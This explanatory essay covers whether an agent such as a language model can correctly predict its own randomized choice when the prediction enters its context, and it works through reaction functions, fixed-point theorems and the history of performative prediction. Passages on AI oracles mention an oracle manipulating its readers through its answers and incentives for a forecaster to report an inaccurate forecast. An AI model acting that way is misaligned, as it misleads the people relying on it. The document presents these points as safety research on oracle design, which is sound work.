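# Self-referential fixed points when an agent predicts its own randomized choice

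## Randomized choices and predictions that affect them

Some agents, such as the language models behind chatbots, choose partly at random, so they may give different answers to the same question. An agent like this has some probability of taking each option, and someone can ask it what those probabilities are. But the agent may still see the question and its answer when it chooses, and they may change the probabilities. A prediction that is still correct after the agent has made it is a *fixed point*, the mathematical term for a value that a function maps to itself. Whether such a prediction exists depends on how the agent's choices respond to what it announces.

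### How a language model chooses

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A separate step, called *sampling*, then draws one word at random according to these probabilities. The model computes new probabilities from the text with the drawn word added. If the draw was "all", the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77.

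The *context* is everything the model conditions on when it chooses: the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, and whatever the model has written so far. The model's own words enter the next computation the same way the user's do, so a sentence in which the model describes itself is also an input to what it does next.

The probabilities also depend on a setting, the *temperature*. The network first gives each token a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Temperature, written τ, comes in just before that, as a divisor of the scores:

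probability of word w = exp(score of w / τ) / sum of exp(score / τ) over all words

In the textbook example, the scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and a temperature of 1 gives the probabilities above. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, it falls to 0.27, close to the 0.25 of a uniform choice among the four words. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely word, and sampling approaches it as the temperature approaches zero. With the same model and context, greedy decoding produces the same text every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that this text tends to be generic and repetitive, so people mostly prefer to sample.

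With two options, sampling at temperature τ raises the odds at temperature 1 to the power 1/τ. A model that picks heads over tails at odds of 7 to 3 when the temperature is 1 will pick heads about 84% of the time at 0.5, about 60% of the time at 2, and always under greedy decoding. The probability of heads therefore depends on the temperature, which is normally a setting of the sampling program and doesn't appear in the text.

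An agent's *choice distribution* is the set of probabilities with which it takes each option in a given context, with settings of this kind held fixed. If a model answers with a single word and no prior reasoning, its choice distribution is its probabilities for the words that name the options. But many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and by the last word that reasoning is part of the context and may have nearly settled the answer. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping Against All Odds* that the final probabilities are then for the answer given that particular reasoning. Another run might reason its way to the other option. The choice distribution for the original context is therefore an average over all the reasoning the model could produce, and in practice one estimates it by running the model many times and counting how often it chooses each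 option.

### Choosing at random on purpose

The randomness in sampling is mostly a by-product of how the text gets written. An agent can also randomize deliberately, aiming for particular odds such as "heads with probability 70%". Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and it is useful when others could exploit a predictable choice. For example, a tax office that audits at random is harder to cheat than one that follows a known pattern.

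An agent with a random number generator can easily make a 70/30 choice between heads and tails by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and choosing heads if it is below 0.7. A language model that must answer in one word, without such a tool, has to get its randomness from the sampling step. At temperature 1, the score of "heads" then has to be about 0.85 higher than that of "tails".

Models trained to follow instructions generally fall far short of matching the probabilities they are asked to sample with. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose between A and B with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30. It answered A in all 200 calls. Across the paper's tasks, the gap between the two highest token scores ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. At a gap of 14, a 70/30 split would require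 a temperature of almost 17, but the maximum available was 2.

More recent models do much the same. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. When the two letters had unequal probabilities, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies, whereas following the instruction exactly would have produced about 166. When the models could call a random number generator, each chose the less likely letter between 168 and 179 times.

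An instruction to choose heads 70% of the time is therefore poor evidence about an agent's choice distribution. A *self-prediction*, the agent's own statement of its choice distribution, has to match what the agent does. If the agent always takes heads, the correct self-prediction is 100% heads, whatever the instruction said. The same GPT-4o that answered A every time correctly wrote down 0.70 and 0.30 when Jang and colleagues asked it to describe the distribution, but it was describing the target it had been set.

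### Predicting a choice and predicting its odds

One toss can settle the prediction "it will be heads", but it can't refute "heads has a probability of 70%", since both heads and tails are compatible with that. For an agent that chooses heads 70% of the time, "heads" is the best single guess, though it is wrong 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues similarly point out that an individual sample has no correct answer to check it against. They gave the model each prompt 100 times and compared frequencies.

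The usual standard for probability forecasts is *calibration*. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, defines forecasts of yes-or-no events as calibrated if, among all the occasions when the forecaster gives a probability v, the event happens a fraction v of the time. Calibration is a property of a whole collection of forecasts, so a weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every day can be calibrated over the year and still be badly off on most particular days. A language model allows a stricter test because an experimenter can restore the same context and sample from it again, which is impossible with a day's weather. Foster puts the margin of error, for a choice near even odds, at about nine percentage points with 120 replies and 4.5 points with 480, which is enough to distinguish a true probability of 70% from one of 52%.

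An agent that predicts "I will choose heads" can make the prediction true by choosing heads. If it instead predicts a 70% chance of heads, no single choice can make the prediction true. The prediction is correct only if the agent's probability of choosing heads is 70% given a context that now includes the prediction.

### The reaction function

Suppose an agent picks heads 70% of the time if nothing is announced. It then announces "70% heads", and with that announcement in its context it picks heads only 52% of the time, perhaps because the reminder that it leans towards heads makes it even things out. The announcement is wrong because the agent made it. An observer who had estimated the same 70% from earlier runs and kept it private would have been right about any run without an announcement. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have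 no influence on events, from public ones, which may. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) discuss this distinction in *Performative Prediction* and give the example of a traffic service whose forecast that a road will be quiet leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it.

The figures of 70% and 52% are illustrative, but language models do react to text about their own choices. In one of Foster's treatments, the models made ten choices in a row at prescribed odds of one half, with a list of their earlier choices in view. Five of the six models came out close to even overall, but by switching letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, where a fair coin would switch about half the time. The effect runs in the same direction as in the example, but its size is weak evidence of how a model would respond to "70% heads", because a list of past choices differs from a stated probability.

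The *reaction function* f maps each prediction p to the choice distribution f(p) that results when the agent announces p. With two options, one number is enough, such as the probability of heads, and in the example f(0.70) = 0.52. The function also covers predictions the agent would never announce on its own. An experimenter could estimate f by writing each value of p into the context in turn and sampling many times. The original 70% comes from a context with no announcement, which Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, calls the no-information baseline.

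A fixed point, or consistent self-prediction, is a prediction p with

f(p) = p

A fixed point is a probability p that remains correct after the agent announces it. This means f(p) = p, where f gives the probability that results from an announcement. With more than two options, p is a list of probabilities that add up to one, and the equation must hold for every entry. If announcements have no effect, f returns the same value, such as 0.70, whatever the agent announces. The fixed point is then 0.70, and the problem is ordinary forecasting.

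In the example, 0.70 is not a fixed point, because announcing 70% changes the probability of heads to 52%. Announcing 52% instead may change it again. Suppose that each extra percentage point of announced heads lowers the real probability by half a point. Then f(p) = 0.87 − 0.5p, and announcing 52% leads to 61%. The fixed point is the solution of p = 0.87 − 0.5p, which is 0.58. An agent that announces 58% picks heads 58% of the time, so its prediction is correct, even though the probability was 70% before any announcement. An agent that looked only at how it behaves without an announcement could not have found this answer.

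### An older question about forecasts

The problem is older than AI. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that invalidated it. The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) contrasted Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can alter, with a solvent bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it will. In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). By then Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, had replied to Morgenstern with proofs that a correct public forecast can exist. Since 2020 machine learning researchers have studied the same feedback as *performative prediction*.

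Merton's bank also makes a good reaction function. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

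If the newspaper announces a 50% chance of a run, the actual probability is 47.6%, so the forecast is slightly wrong. The subtracted term is zero only at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the forecast is correct if the newspaper prints any of these values. The bank's chance of a run can therefore be 10% or 90%, depending on which equally accurate forecast the newspaper prints.

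## How asking about the odds changes the odds

In the bank example, a newspaper makes the forecast and other people react to it. An agent that predicts its own choice does both, and the prediction reaches the choice through the agent's context. The argument has three premises:

1. The probability that an agent takes an option depends on its context.
2. When someone asks the agent about that probability, the question becomes part of the context.
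3. When the agent answers, the answer becomes part of the context too.

By the time the agent chooses, its context may differ from the one the question was about, and its probabilities may differ too.

A language model that answers and then chooses in the same conversation meets all three premises. *Heads or Tails* (2025) uses a causal model in which the input and the output so far both help cause each new token, so the question and the answer both help cause a later "heads" or "tails". People are in much the same position when they say how likely they are to order the fish and then remember saying it.

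The premises show only that the probabilities can change. A choice can depend on the context without depending on every sentence in it, and in some setups the agent's answer is not an input to its choice.

### When the answer makes no difference

An experimenter can ask for the prediction in one run and observe the choice in another. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) began their questions with "Suppose you were asked the following", gave a prompt, and asked the model for some property of its reply, such as the second character. They then gave the model the same prompt in a separate context and looked at what it wrote. The prediction could not affect the reply, because it was not in the model's context when the model replied.

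A *hypothetical query* is a question about the choice distribution in a context that contains neither the question nor its answer. Anyone with access to the model can check the answer by running the model in that context. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests tools for predicting how a model responds to altered inputs, similarly notes that someone with such access could run the altered input instead of predicting the response. A *self-including query* is about the choice distribution in the context that contains both the question and the answer given to it. To check that answer, an experimenter has to leave it in the context and sample the choice many times.

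Even within one run, the agent's answer may not affect its choice. A program could delete the question and the answer before the agent chooses. Or the agent may already have handed the decision to a random number generator, in which case no announcement can change the odds.

The answer can also feed into the choice but have almost no effect, particularly if the agent strongly favours one option. Suppose, for illustration, that an announcement lowers the lead of "heads" over "tails" in a model's token scores by two points, at a temperature of 1. If the lead was 0.85, the probability of heads falls from 70% to about 24%. If the lead was 14, well within the range that Jang and colleagues measured, the probability of tails rises from about one in 1.2 million to about one in 160,000, which no one would notice in a few hundred replies. Self-prediction is therefore most easily disturbed in agents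 whose choices are really random.

### Three probabilities of heads

Asking a question and answering it are separate changes to the context, and each can have its own effect. Take an agent with the following invented figures, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(heads | context) = 0.70

P(heads | context, question) = 0.60

P(heads | context, question, answer p) = 0.87 − 0.5p

If no one asks for its odds, the agent picks heads 70% of the time. If someone asks but the agent has to choose before answering, it picks heads 60% of the time, perhaps because the question draws attention to its bias. If it answers before choosing, its odds follow the reaction function from the earlier example, and 58% is the only accurate answer.

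The first two probabilities don't depend on what the agent reports, so estimating them is ordinary forecasting. The third depends on the reported number p, so a correct report has to satisfy

P(heads | context, question, answer p) = p

which is the fixed-point equation f(p) = p.

The question "How likely are you to choose heads?" could be about what an agent would choose if it weren't asked (the hypothetical query) or what it will choose after answering (the self-including query). If an agent would choose heads 70% of the time without being asked, but does so 52% of the time after saying "70%", its answer is right for the hypothetical query and wrong for the self-including one. A mismatch between a model's stated odds and its next choices is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge, unless the wording of the question made clear which context it was about.

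To measure the probability given the question alone, an experimenter has to prevent or replace the answer, because most agents will answer if they can. Heitzig includes the question-only case in the reaction function as f(∅), the reaction to an empty report, which one can read as a refusal to answer. If the experimenter instead lets the agent answer freely and counts heads over all runs, the result is an average over the answers. Suppose the agent above says 70% in half the runs and 50% in the other half. It then picks heads 52% of the time after the first answer and 62% after the second, or 57% overall. A private forecast of 57% would be accurate for the whole set of runs, although both of the agent's announcements were wrong.

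### Asking as if nobody will read the answer

Researchers disagree about which of these questions an AI system should answer. The case for hypothetical queries comes from work on *oracles*, AI systems that can act only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worried that a capable oracle could use its answers to manipulate its readers. They proposed the *counterfactual oracle*. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure event" prevents anyone from ever seeing the oracle's answer. An automated system later compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer.

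The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when its answer has no readers. If F is the quantity in question and E is the erasure event, its best answer is

answer = E(F | E)

or the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Since an unread answer can't influence F, there is no fixed point to find.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read the forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 with no forecast made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. For that company, a public forecast x comes true if x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5. With training, the network's error fell to zero in the episodes where the forecast was erased, but not in those where it was public. Training doesn't push the counterfactual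 oracle toward 10.5, because the oracle gets feedback only from episodes in which its forecasts have no effect.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) later took up the idea in its proposal for a non-agentic "Scientist AI", which would predict events without having goals of its own. One safeguard is to ask it questions on the assumption that its output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes the output immediately.

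People who want a warning often need an answer of this kind. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to defeat themselves. Suppose that a dam has a 40% chance of failing if nobody does anything, and that engineers who hear this will make repairs that cut the risk to 2%. The 40% forecast turns out to be badly wrong, but hearing it leads the engineers to repair the dam. A self-consistent forecast might be 10%, if engineers who heard that figure would make only enough repairs to bring the risk down to 10%.

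Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". People who consult an oracle know when they ask that they will read the answer, so the assumption that they won't is false. They also consult it because they want the answer to influence them. He prefers the self-including question and accepts that it can have several consistent answers, so he has the oracle report a set of values.

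The objection holds for anyone who wants to know what will actually happen. An investor who relies on a profit forecast of 6 will be off by 1.8. The objection has less force for the dam engineers, who want to know what would happen in a world they intend to avoid. An agent that announces its own odds and then chooses with the announcement in its context is in the investor's position. The statement "70%, if I had not said so" may be true, but it doesn't give the probability with which the agent is about to choose.

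Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions that suppose the answer has no readers or no effect. He also cites Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) as proponents of counterfactual questions, but in *The Scientist AI* their questions suppose that the system has given a particular answer, so his objection doesn't apply. During training, they would ask how likely an event would be if the system answered q, for many values of q, and the replies together would trace out the reaction function. They acknowledge that getting accurate replies to such questions is still an open practical problem.

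Events test only the answer that someone actually gives. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes between being correct under the condition that occurs and being correct under conditions that don't. If a newspaper's editors print 10% as the chance of a bank run, they never learn what would have happened if they had printed 90%. But an experimenter working with a language model can go back and try the other answers.

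Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use both kinds of question, at different stages. They train a predictor to estimate the probability of y, given background x, if the system's published answer were q. Each such question has a single correct reply relative to the predictor's data and assumptions, so the training target involves no fixed point. A separate program then decides what to publish, looking for a q that satisfies

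q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate. They note that several values of q may satisfy this, or none. In the example with heads and tails, it is a plain fact that announcing 70% leads to 52% and that announcing 60% leads to 57%. The fixed-point problem arises only when the agent has to decide which number to announce.

A prediction affects events through people's reaction to it, so *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests asking a forecaster to take that reaction as given and predict what follows. For example, an analyst could estimate how likely a bank is to fail if a tenth of its depositors withdraw their money. Publishing that estimate wouldn't make it wrong, provided it affects the bank only through the withdrawals. This method doesn't help with self-prediction, because the agent's reaction to its announcement is the choice itself, and the probability of heads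 given that the agent picks heads is 100%.

### The answer as an intervention

In the study of causality, do(answer = q) is standard notation for something outside the system setting the answer to q, as opposed to someone learning that the answer was q. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand gives no evidence about the weather. Heitzig remarks that an oracle should treat its report as an intervention if it models the report as the product of earlier causes, such as its own parameters.

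He takes the point from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which illustrates it with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of what the expert opened and found, then has to choose a box without being told where the prize is. It picks each box half the time, as the expert did. But whenever the expert opened box 1, the prize was there. If the model picks box 1 and treats its pick as another observation, it therefore puts the probability of finding the prize at 1, when the real chance is one half.

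Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused it. The location did not cause the model's choice, so the model should treat that choice as an intervention and leave its beliefs about the location unchanged. It then correctly predicts a 50% chance of success.

An agent reasoning about its own odds can make the same mistake. Suppose an operator tosses a fair coin to decide which of two versions of an agent to run. The first version picks heads 90% of the time and the second 30%, whatever they announce, and neither knows which version it is. Overall, the agent picks heads in 60% of runs. Suppose also that, by habit, the first version has always announced 90% and the second 30%.

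The agent now looks for a consistent prediction. If it treats the announcement "90%" as evidence, it infers that it must be the heads-leaning version, so 90% seems correct. The same reasoning makes 30% seem correct. But if both versions reason like this and settle on 90%, the announcement no longer distinguishes them, and heads still comes up in 60% of runs. If the agent treats the announcement as an intervention, it recognises that its answer can't change which version the operator started. Then f(p) is 0.60 for every p, so the only fixed point is 60%, not the 90% or 30% it found by treating the announcement as evidence.

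Ortega and colleagues show that conditioning and intervening give the same result when the hidden cause is observed, as it would be if the agent knew its version. Heitzig adds that they also agree when someone outside gives the predictor the reports to consider, as an experimenter does by writing "70% heads" into a model's context. Collecting conversations in which the model came up with "70%" by itself is riskier, because any earlier reasoning towards heads could have raised both the announced figure and the chance of heads. An experimenter who left that reasoning out of the analysis would see the two rise together even if the announcement had no effect.

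Assuming that nobody reads a prediction can mislead in a similar way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking a model to predict a world in which people ignore its output. People seldom ignore powerful predictors, so the model may treat the assumption as evidence that something strange is going on, and this would change its prediction. Using a random number generator to decide when to ignore the output avoids this problem, because the generator's result carries no information about the rest of the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures have the same advantage. Neither method helps if people then consult another predictor. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, since the first oracle may anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

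*A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025) describes a causal model of writing in which a hidden context, such as the writer's intention, shapes both the beginning of a text and its continuation. Under this causal model, a prompt is an intervention, so it should not change beliefs about the hidden context. But a language model learns from finished texts how beginnings and continuations go together, so it treats the prompt as evidence about the context.

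Suppose a model has learned from two equally common kinds of writer, who choose heads 90% and 30% of the time. With no other clues, it picks heads 60% of the time. If its context includes its own statement "I choose heads 90% of the time", it may shift to a weighting of 80% to 20% in favour of the heads-leaning writers. The probability of heads is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. In the case of the boxes, the mistaken inference didn't move the prize, but here the model draws its choice from the shifted probabilities, so its statement brings the actual chance of heads closer to the stated 90%. Foster's models moved in the opposite direction, switching letters to even out their earlier choices, so finding out whether an announcement raises or lowers the odds it describes requires measurement.

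## When a consistent self-prediction exists

If an agent's actual odds change continuously with the odds it announces, at least one correct announcement exists. This holds whether the agent leans towards the announced odds or away from them. The proof for two options takes only a few lines.

### The proof for two options

Let p be the announced probability of heads and f(p) the probability that results, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that f is *continuous*, which roughly means that its graph has no jumps: a small enough change in the announcement changes the odds by as little as one likes. The amount by which the announcement falls short of the truth is

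g(p) = f(p) − p

Let g(p) = f(p) − p, which is continuous because f is. If the agent announces 0%, the real probability can't be lower, so g(0) is at least 0. If it announces 100%, the real probability can't be higher, so g(1) is at most 0. By the *intermediate value theorem*, g(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and so f(p) = p.

Take an agent that leans against its own forecast:

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

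The agent picks heads 80% of the time after announcing a 0% chance of heads, 32% of the time after announcing 80%, and 20% of the time after announcing 100%. Although announcing a higher chance of heads makes heads less likely, one announcement is correct. The actual probability of heads minus the announced probability p is g(p) = 0.8 − 1.6p, which falls from 0.8 at p = 0 to −0.8 at p = 1 and equals zero only at p = 0.5. After announcing 50%, the agent picks heads 50% of the time.

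### The reply to Morgenstern

Morgenstern argued against public forecasts on the grounds that a forecaster who corrects a forecast for the public's reaction faces an endless regress, because the public reacts to each corrected forecast too. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied with a model of the market for a typical commodity, in which a public price forecast affects suppliers' expectations, which in turn affect the price. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the model reduces to p = R(P), where P is the public forecast, p is the price that follows, and R is a reaction function. A correct forecast exists if R is continuous and bounded.

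Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, quotes their conclusion at length. They describe continuity and boundedness as sufficient but not necessary conditions, and claim only that a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is.

The theorem holds even if the regress never ends. The philosopher Roger Buck had taken it to mean that a series of corrected forecasts can converge on the right value, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) objected to this reading in *Reflexive Prediction*. If f(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who announces 80% sees 20%, corrects the forecast to 20%, and then sees 80%, so the corrections alternate forever, even though a forecast of 50% would have been correct.

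Simon's 1954 proof dealt with election polls. A published forecast may win votes for the leading candidate because people like to back a winner (a bandwagon effect), or it may drive votes to the other side (an underdog effect). As an invented example, suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that in a close race, each point by which a forecast puts her above 50% lowers her vote by 1.5 points. If a pollster publishes 52%, she loses with 49%. But if the pollster publishes 50.8%, her vote falls by 1.2 points to 50.8%, and the forecast is correct. If each point above 50% instead raises her vote by half a point, the correct public forecast is 54%.

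Real effects are probably much weaker than these. Rochberg cites a review of the research up to 1967 that found no evidence of large net effects from polls and early returns, and some evidence of several small ones.

The 1954 result doesn't extend to every economy. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

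### Smooth odds and discrete choices

Some critics reject the assumption of continuity because a voter picks one candidate or the other, with nothing in between. The debate went on for decades, and Simon (1997) returned to it in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*. A year later, the cosmologist John Barrow defended his book *Impossibility* against a reviewer, Steven Durlauf, in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. Barrow wrote that Brouwer's theorem, the general form of the argument above, "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

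If every voter would support a candidate when a forecast put her below 50% and desert her otherwise, her share would jump from 100% to 0% at that threshold, and no forecast would be right. If voters change their minds at many different forecast levels, her share moves in small steps, which a continuous curve approximates well in a large electorate. Simon's assumption of continuity is therefore partly an assumption about how much voters differ.

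The objection has less force against an agent that chooses at random. The choice is discrete, but the fixed-point equation is about the probability of heads, which can take any value from 0 to 1. In a language model sampling at a fixed temperature above zero, that probability is a continuous function of the token scores. (Under greedy decoding it can only be 0 or 1, and then a jump may leave no fixed point.)

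The announcement is also discrete. If a model always announces whole percentages, such as 58% or 59%, f has only 101 inputs and continuity has no meaning, but a version of the proof still works. Since g is at least zero at 0% and at most zero at 100%, there must be two neighbouring announcements where g is at least zero at the lower one and at most zero at the higher one. If the real odds differ by at most d points between these two, the values of g differ by at most d + 1 points, so the more accurate announcement is off by at most (d + 1)/2 points. For d = 1, some whole percentage is therefore correct to within one point.

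Whether a given model's odds change this gradually is an empirical question. A model might well treat "51% heads" quite differently from "49% heads", because heads is the favourite only in the first.

### More than two options

With three options, a prediction is a list of three probabilities, and all three have to be right at once. The intermediate value theorem can't guarantee this, because correcting one probability may make the others wrong. The general result is *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem*, from 1911. In finitely many dimensions, every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex, non-empty set to itself has a fixed point.

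An agent that plays rock, paper, scissors makes a good example. Suppose that it counters its own announcement: it plays paper with the probability it announced for rock, scissors with the probability it announced for paper, and rock with the probability it announced for scissors. In symbols,

f(a, b, c) = (c, a, b)

where a, b and c are the announced probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. If it announces 50%, 30% and 20%, it plays them 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. A fixed point needs a = c, b = a and c = b, so the only correct announcement is one third for each.

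Each condition in the theorem excludes a particular way for the fixed point to go missing:

- *Continuity* prevents f from jumping over the fixed point.
- A *closed* set includes its own edges. Suppose an agent with two options isn't allowed to announce 0% or 100%, and its real odds always end up halfway between its announcement and certainty, so f(p) = (1 + p)/2. The only fixed point is 100%, which the rule excludes.
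- A *bounded* set doesn't go on forever. If price forecasts had no upper limit, the price could always turn out one dollar higher than the forecast.
- A *convex* set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so it has no holes. Suppose the player of rock, paper, scissors may not announce any forecast in which all three probabilities are within five points of a third. The allowed forecasts now have a hole in the middle, where the only fixed point was.

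If the agent may announce any probabilities, the last three conditions always hold, and only continuity needs to be checked. The probabilities can be 0 or 1, none can exceed 1, and the average of two predictions is another prediction. For three options, the possible predictions form a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one option.

One proof for the triangle starts by dividing it into a grid of small triangles. It labels each grid point with an option that the agent announces with positive probability and chooses no more often than announced. Such an option always exists, because if the agent chose every option it announced with positive probability more often than announced, the real probabilities would add up to more than one. Each corner is therefore labeled with its own option, and each point on an edge has the label of one of that edge's two corners. *Sperner's lemma*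 then guarantees that at least one small triangle has all three labels.

As the grid gets finer, some sequence of these three-label triangles shrinks towards a single prediction, because the whole triangle is closed and bounded. Because f is continuous, the agent chooses no option more often than predicted at that point. The actual and predicted probabilities both add up to one, so they must be equal for every option.

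*When wishful thinking works*, a 2018 post about an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, applies Brouwer's theorem to a person's beliefs about propositions that refer to those same beliefs. If the true probabilities depend continuously on the ones the person assigns, at least one assignment is correct. This closely resembles self-prediction, except that the probabilities depend on what the person believes rather than on what an agent announces.

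### When there is only one

Neither proof shows how many fixed points there are. Finding the number requires knowing how strongly the agent reacts to the announced prediction. The *sensitivity* L, also called the Lipschitz constant, is the largest ratio of the size of the change in f(p) to the size of the change in p. The contrary agent with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p has L = 0.6, since raising the announced probability of heads by one percentage point lowers the actual probability by 0.6 points.

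If L is below 1, there is exactly one fixed point. This follows from *Banach's fixed-point theorem* of 1922, and the proof of uniqueness is short. Suppose that p and q were two different fixed points. Then f(p) = p and f(q) = q, so

|p − q| = |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L |p − q| < |p − q|

and the distance between them would be smaller than itself, which is impossible. The same proof works for any number of options, with |p − q| standing for the distance between two lists of probabilities. Banach's theorem also guarantees that repeated corrections converge on the fixed point, which Brouwer's does not.

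Sensitivity below 1 guarantees a unique fixed point but isn't necessary for one. With two options, if heads never becomes more likely as its announced probability rises, g(p) falls steadily and can be zero only once. Such an agent therefore has exactly one consistent prediction, however strongly it reacts to forecasts, as long as f is continuous. For two fixed points to exist, f must rise between them by as much as p does. In the bank run example, each extra point of announced risk adds about 1.2 points of real risk when the forecast is near 60%, and the bank has three fixed points.

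### Knowing, finding and reporting the fixed point

A forecaster has to know the reaction function to work out the correct announcement, and public forecasters may never learn it. Palacio-Vera points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, knowing the function includes knowing how far suppliers will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast.

An agent can also mispredict its own choice if it misjudges how it reacts to the prediction. Suppose it thinks its reaction function is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is the announced probability of heads, but it reacts half as strongly, so f(p) = 0.8 − 0.3p. It announces 50% and picks heads 65% of the time. The correct announcement was about 62%.

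Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera disputes this for groups whose members do what they expect the others to do, as in a bank run. If such people fully believe a forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one isn't. Similarly, an agent with a random number generator can announce any probability of heads, such as 70%, and then use the generator to choose heads with exactly that probability. Then f(p) = p for every p, so any announcement is correct, and the agent needn't know what it would have done if it had made no announcement.

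Without such a device, someone has to search for the fixed point. With two options, this is easy for an experimenter who can test different announcements. The experimenter first announces a 50% chance of heads. If heads comes up more often than that, there is a fixed point above 50%, and the next test is 75%. If it comes up less often, the next test is 25%. Seven tests narrow the range to less than one percentage point, if each gives a clear result. Estimating the odds to within a point takes about 9,600 replies per test, so the whole search takes roughly 67,000. An agent in the middle of a conversation can't rewind it to try other announcements, so it has to predict its own reactions.

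More options make the search much harder. If probabilities are announced in whole percentages, there are 101 possible announcements for two options, 5,151 for three and more than four trillion for ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that better algorithms can't always avoid this growth. The paper covers models with many parameters whose predictions change the data being predicted. The goal is to find a model that retraining on the changed data would leave unchanged. In the simplest case, such a model is a fixed point of a reaction function with sensitivity L. If L is below 1, repeated retraining finds it. Once L is slightly above 1, finding even an approximate fixed point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even when the reaction function is linear. Computer scientists know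 no efficient method for finding such an equilibrium and doubt that one exists.

Forecasting is easier when the same kind of situation recurs many times and forecasts only have to be calibrated on average, so any one forecast may still be wrong. Perdomo gives an efficient method for this case that learns from past forecasts and outcomes, without knowing the reaction in advance. It produces a forecaster that picks its forecasts partly at random.

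An agent that has found its fixed point may also have no reason to report it. A *strictly proper scoring rule* rewards forecasts for accuracy so that only an honest forecast gets the best expected score, provided the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule there are reaction functions with L below 1, and so with a single fixed point, for which an inaccurate forecast earns a higher expected score than the fixed point does.

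## When no consistent self-prediction exists

If a small change in the announcement makes an agent's odds jump, there may be no correct announcement. The simplest case is an agent that picks heads for certain if the announced probability of heads is below 1/2, and tails for certain otherwise:

f(p) = 1 if p < 1/2

f(p) = 0 if p ≥ 1/2

Any announcement below 50% always leads to heads, so it is more than 50 points too low. An announcement of 50% or more always leads to tails, so it is at least 50 points too high. The least inaccurate announcement is exactly 50%, which is still off by 50 points. The proof for continuous reactions does not apply because f(p) − p jumps from just above 1/2 to −1/2 at p = 1/2 without passing through zero.

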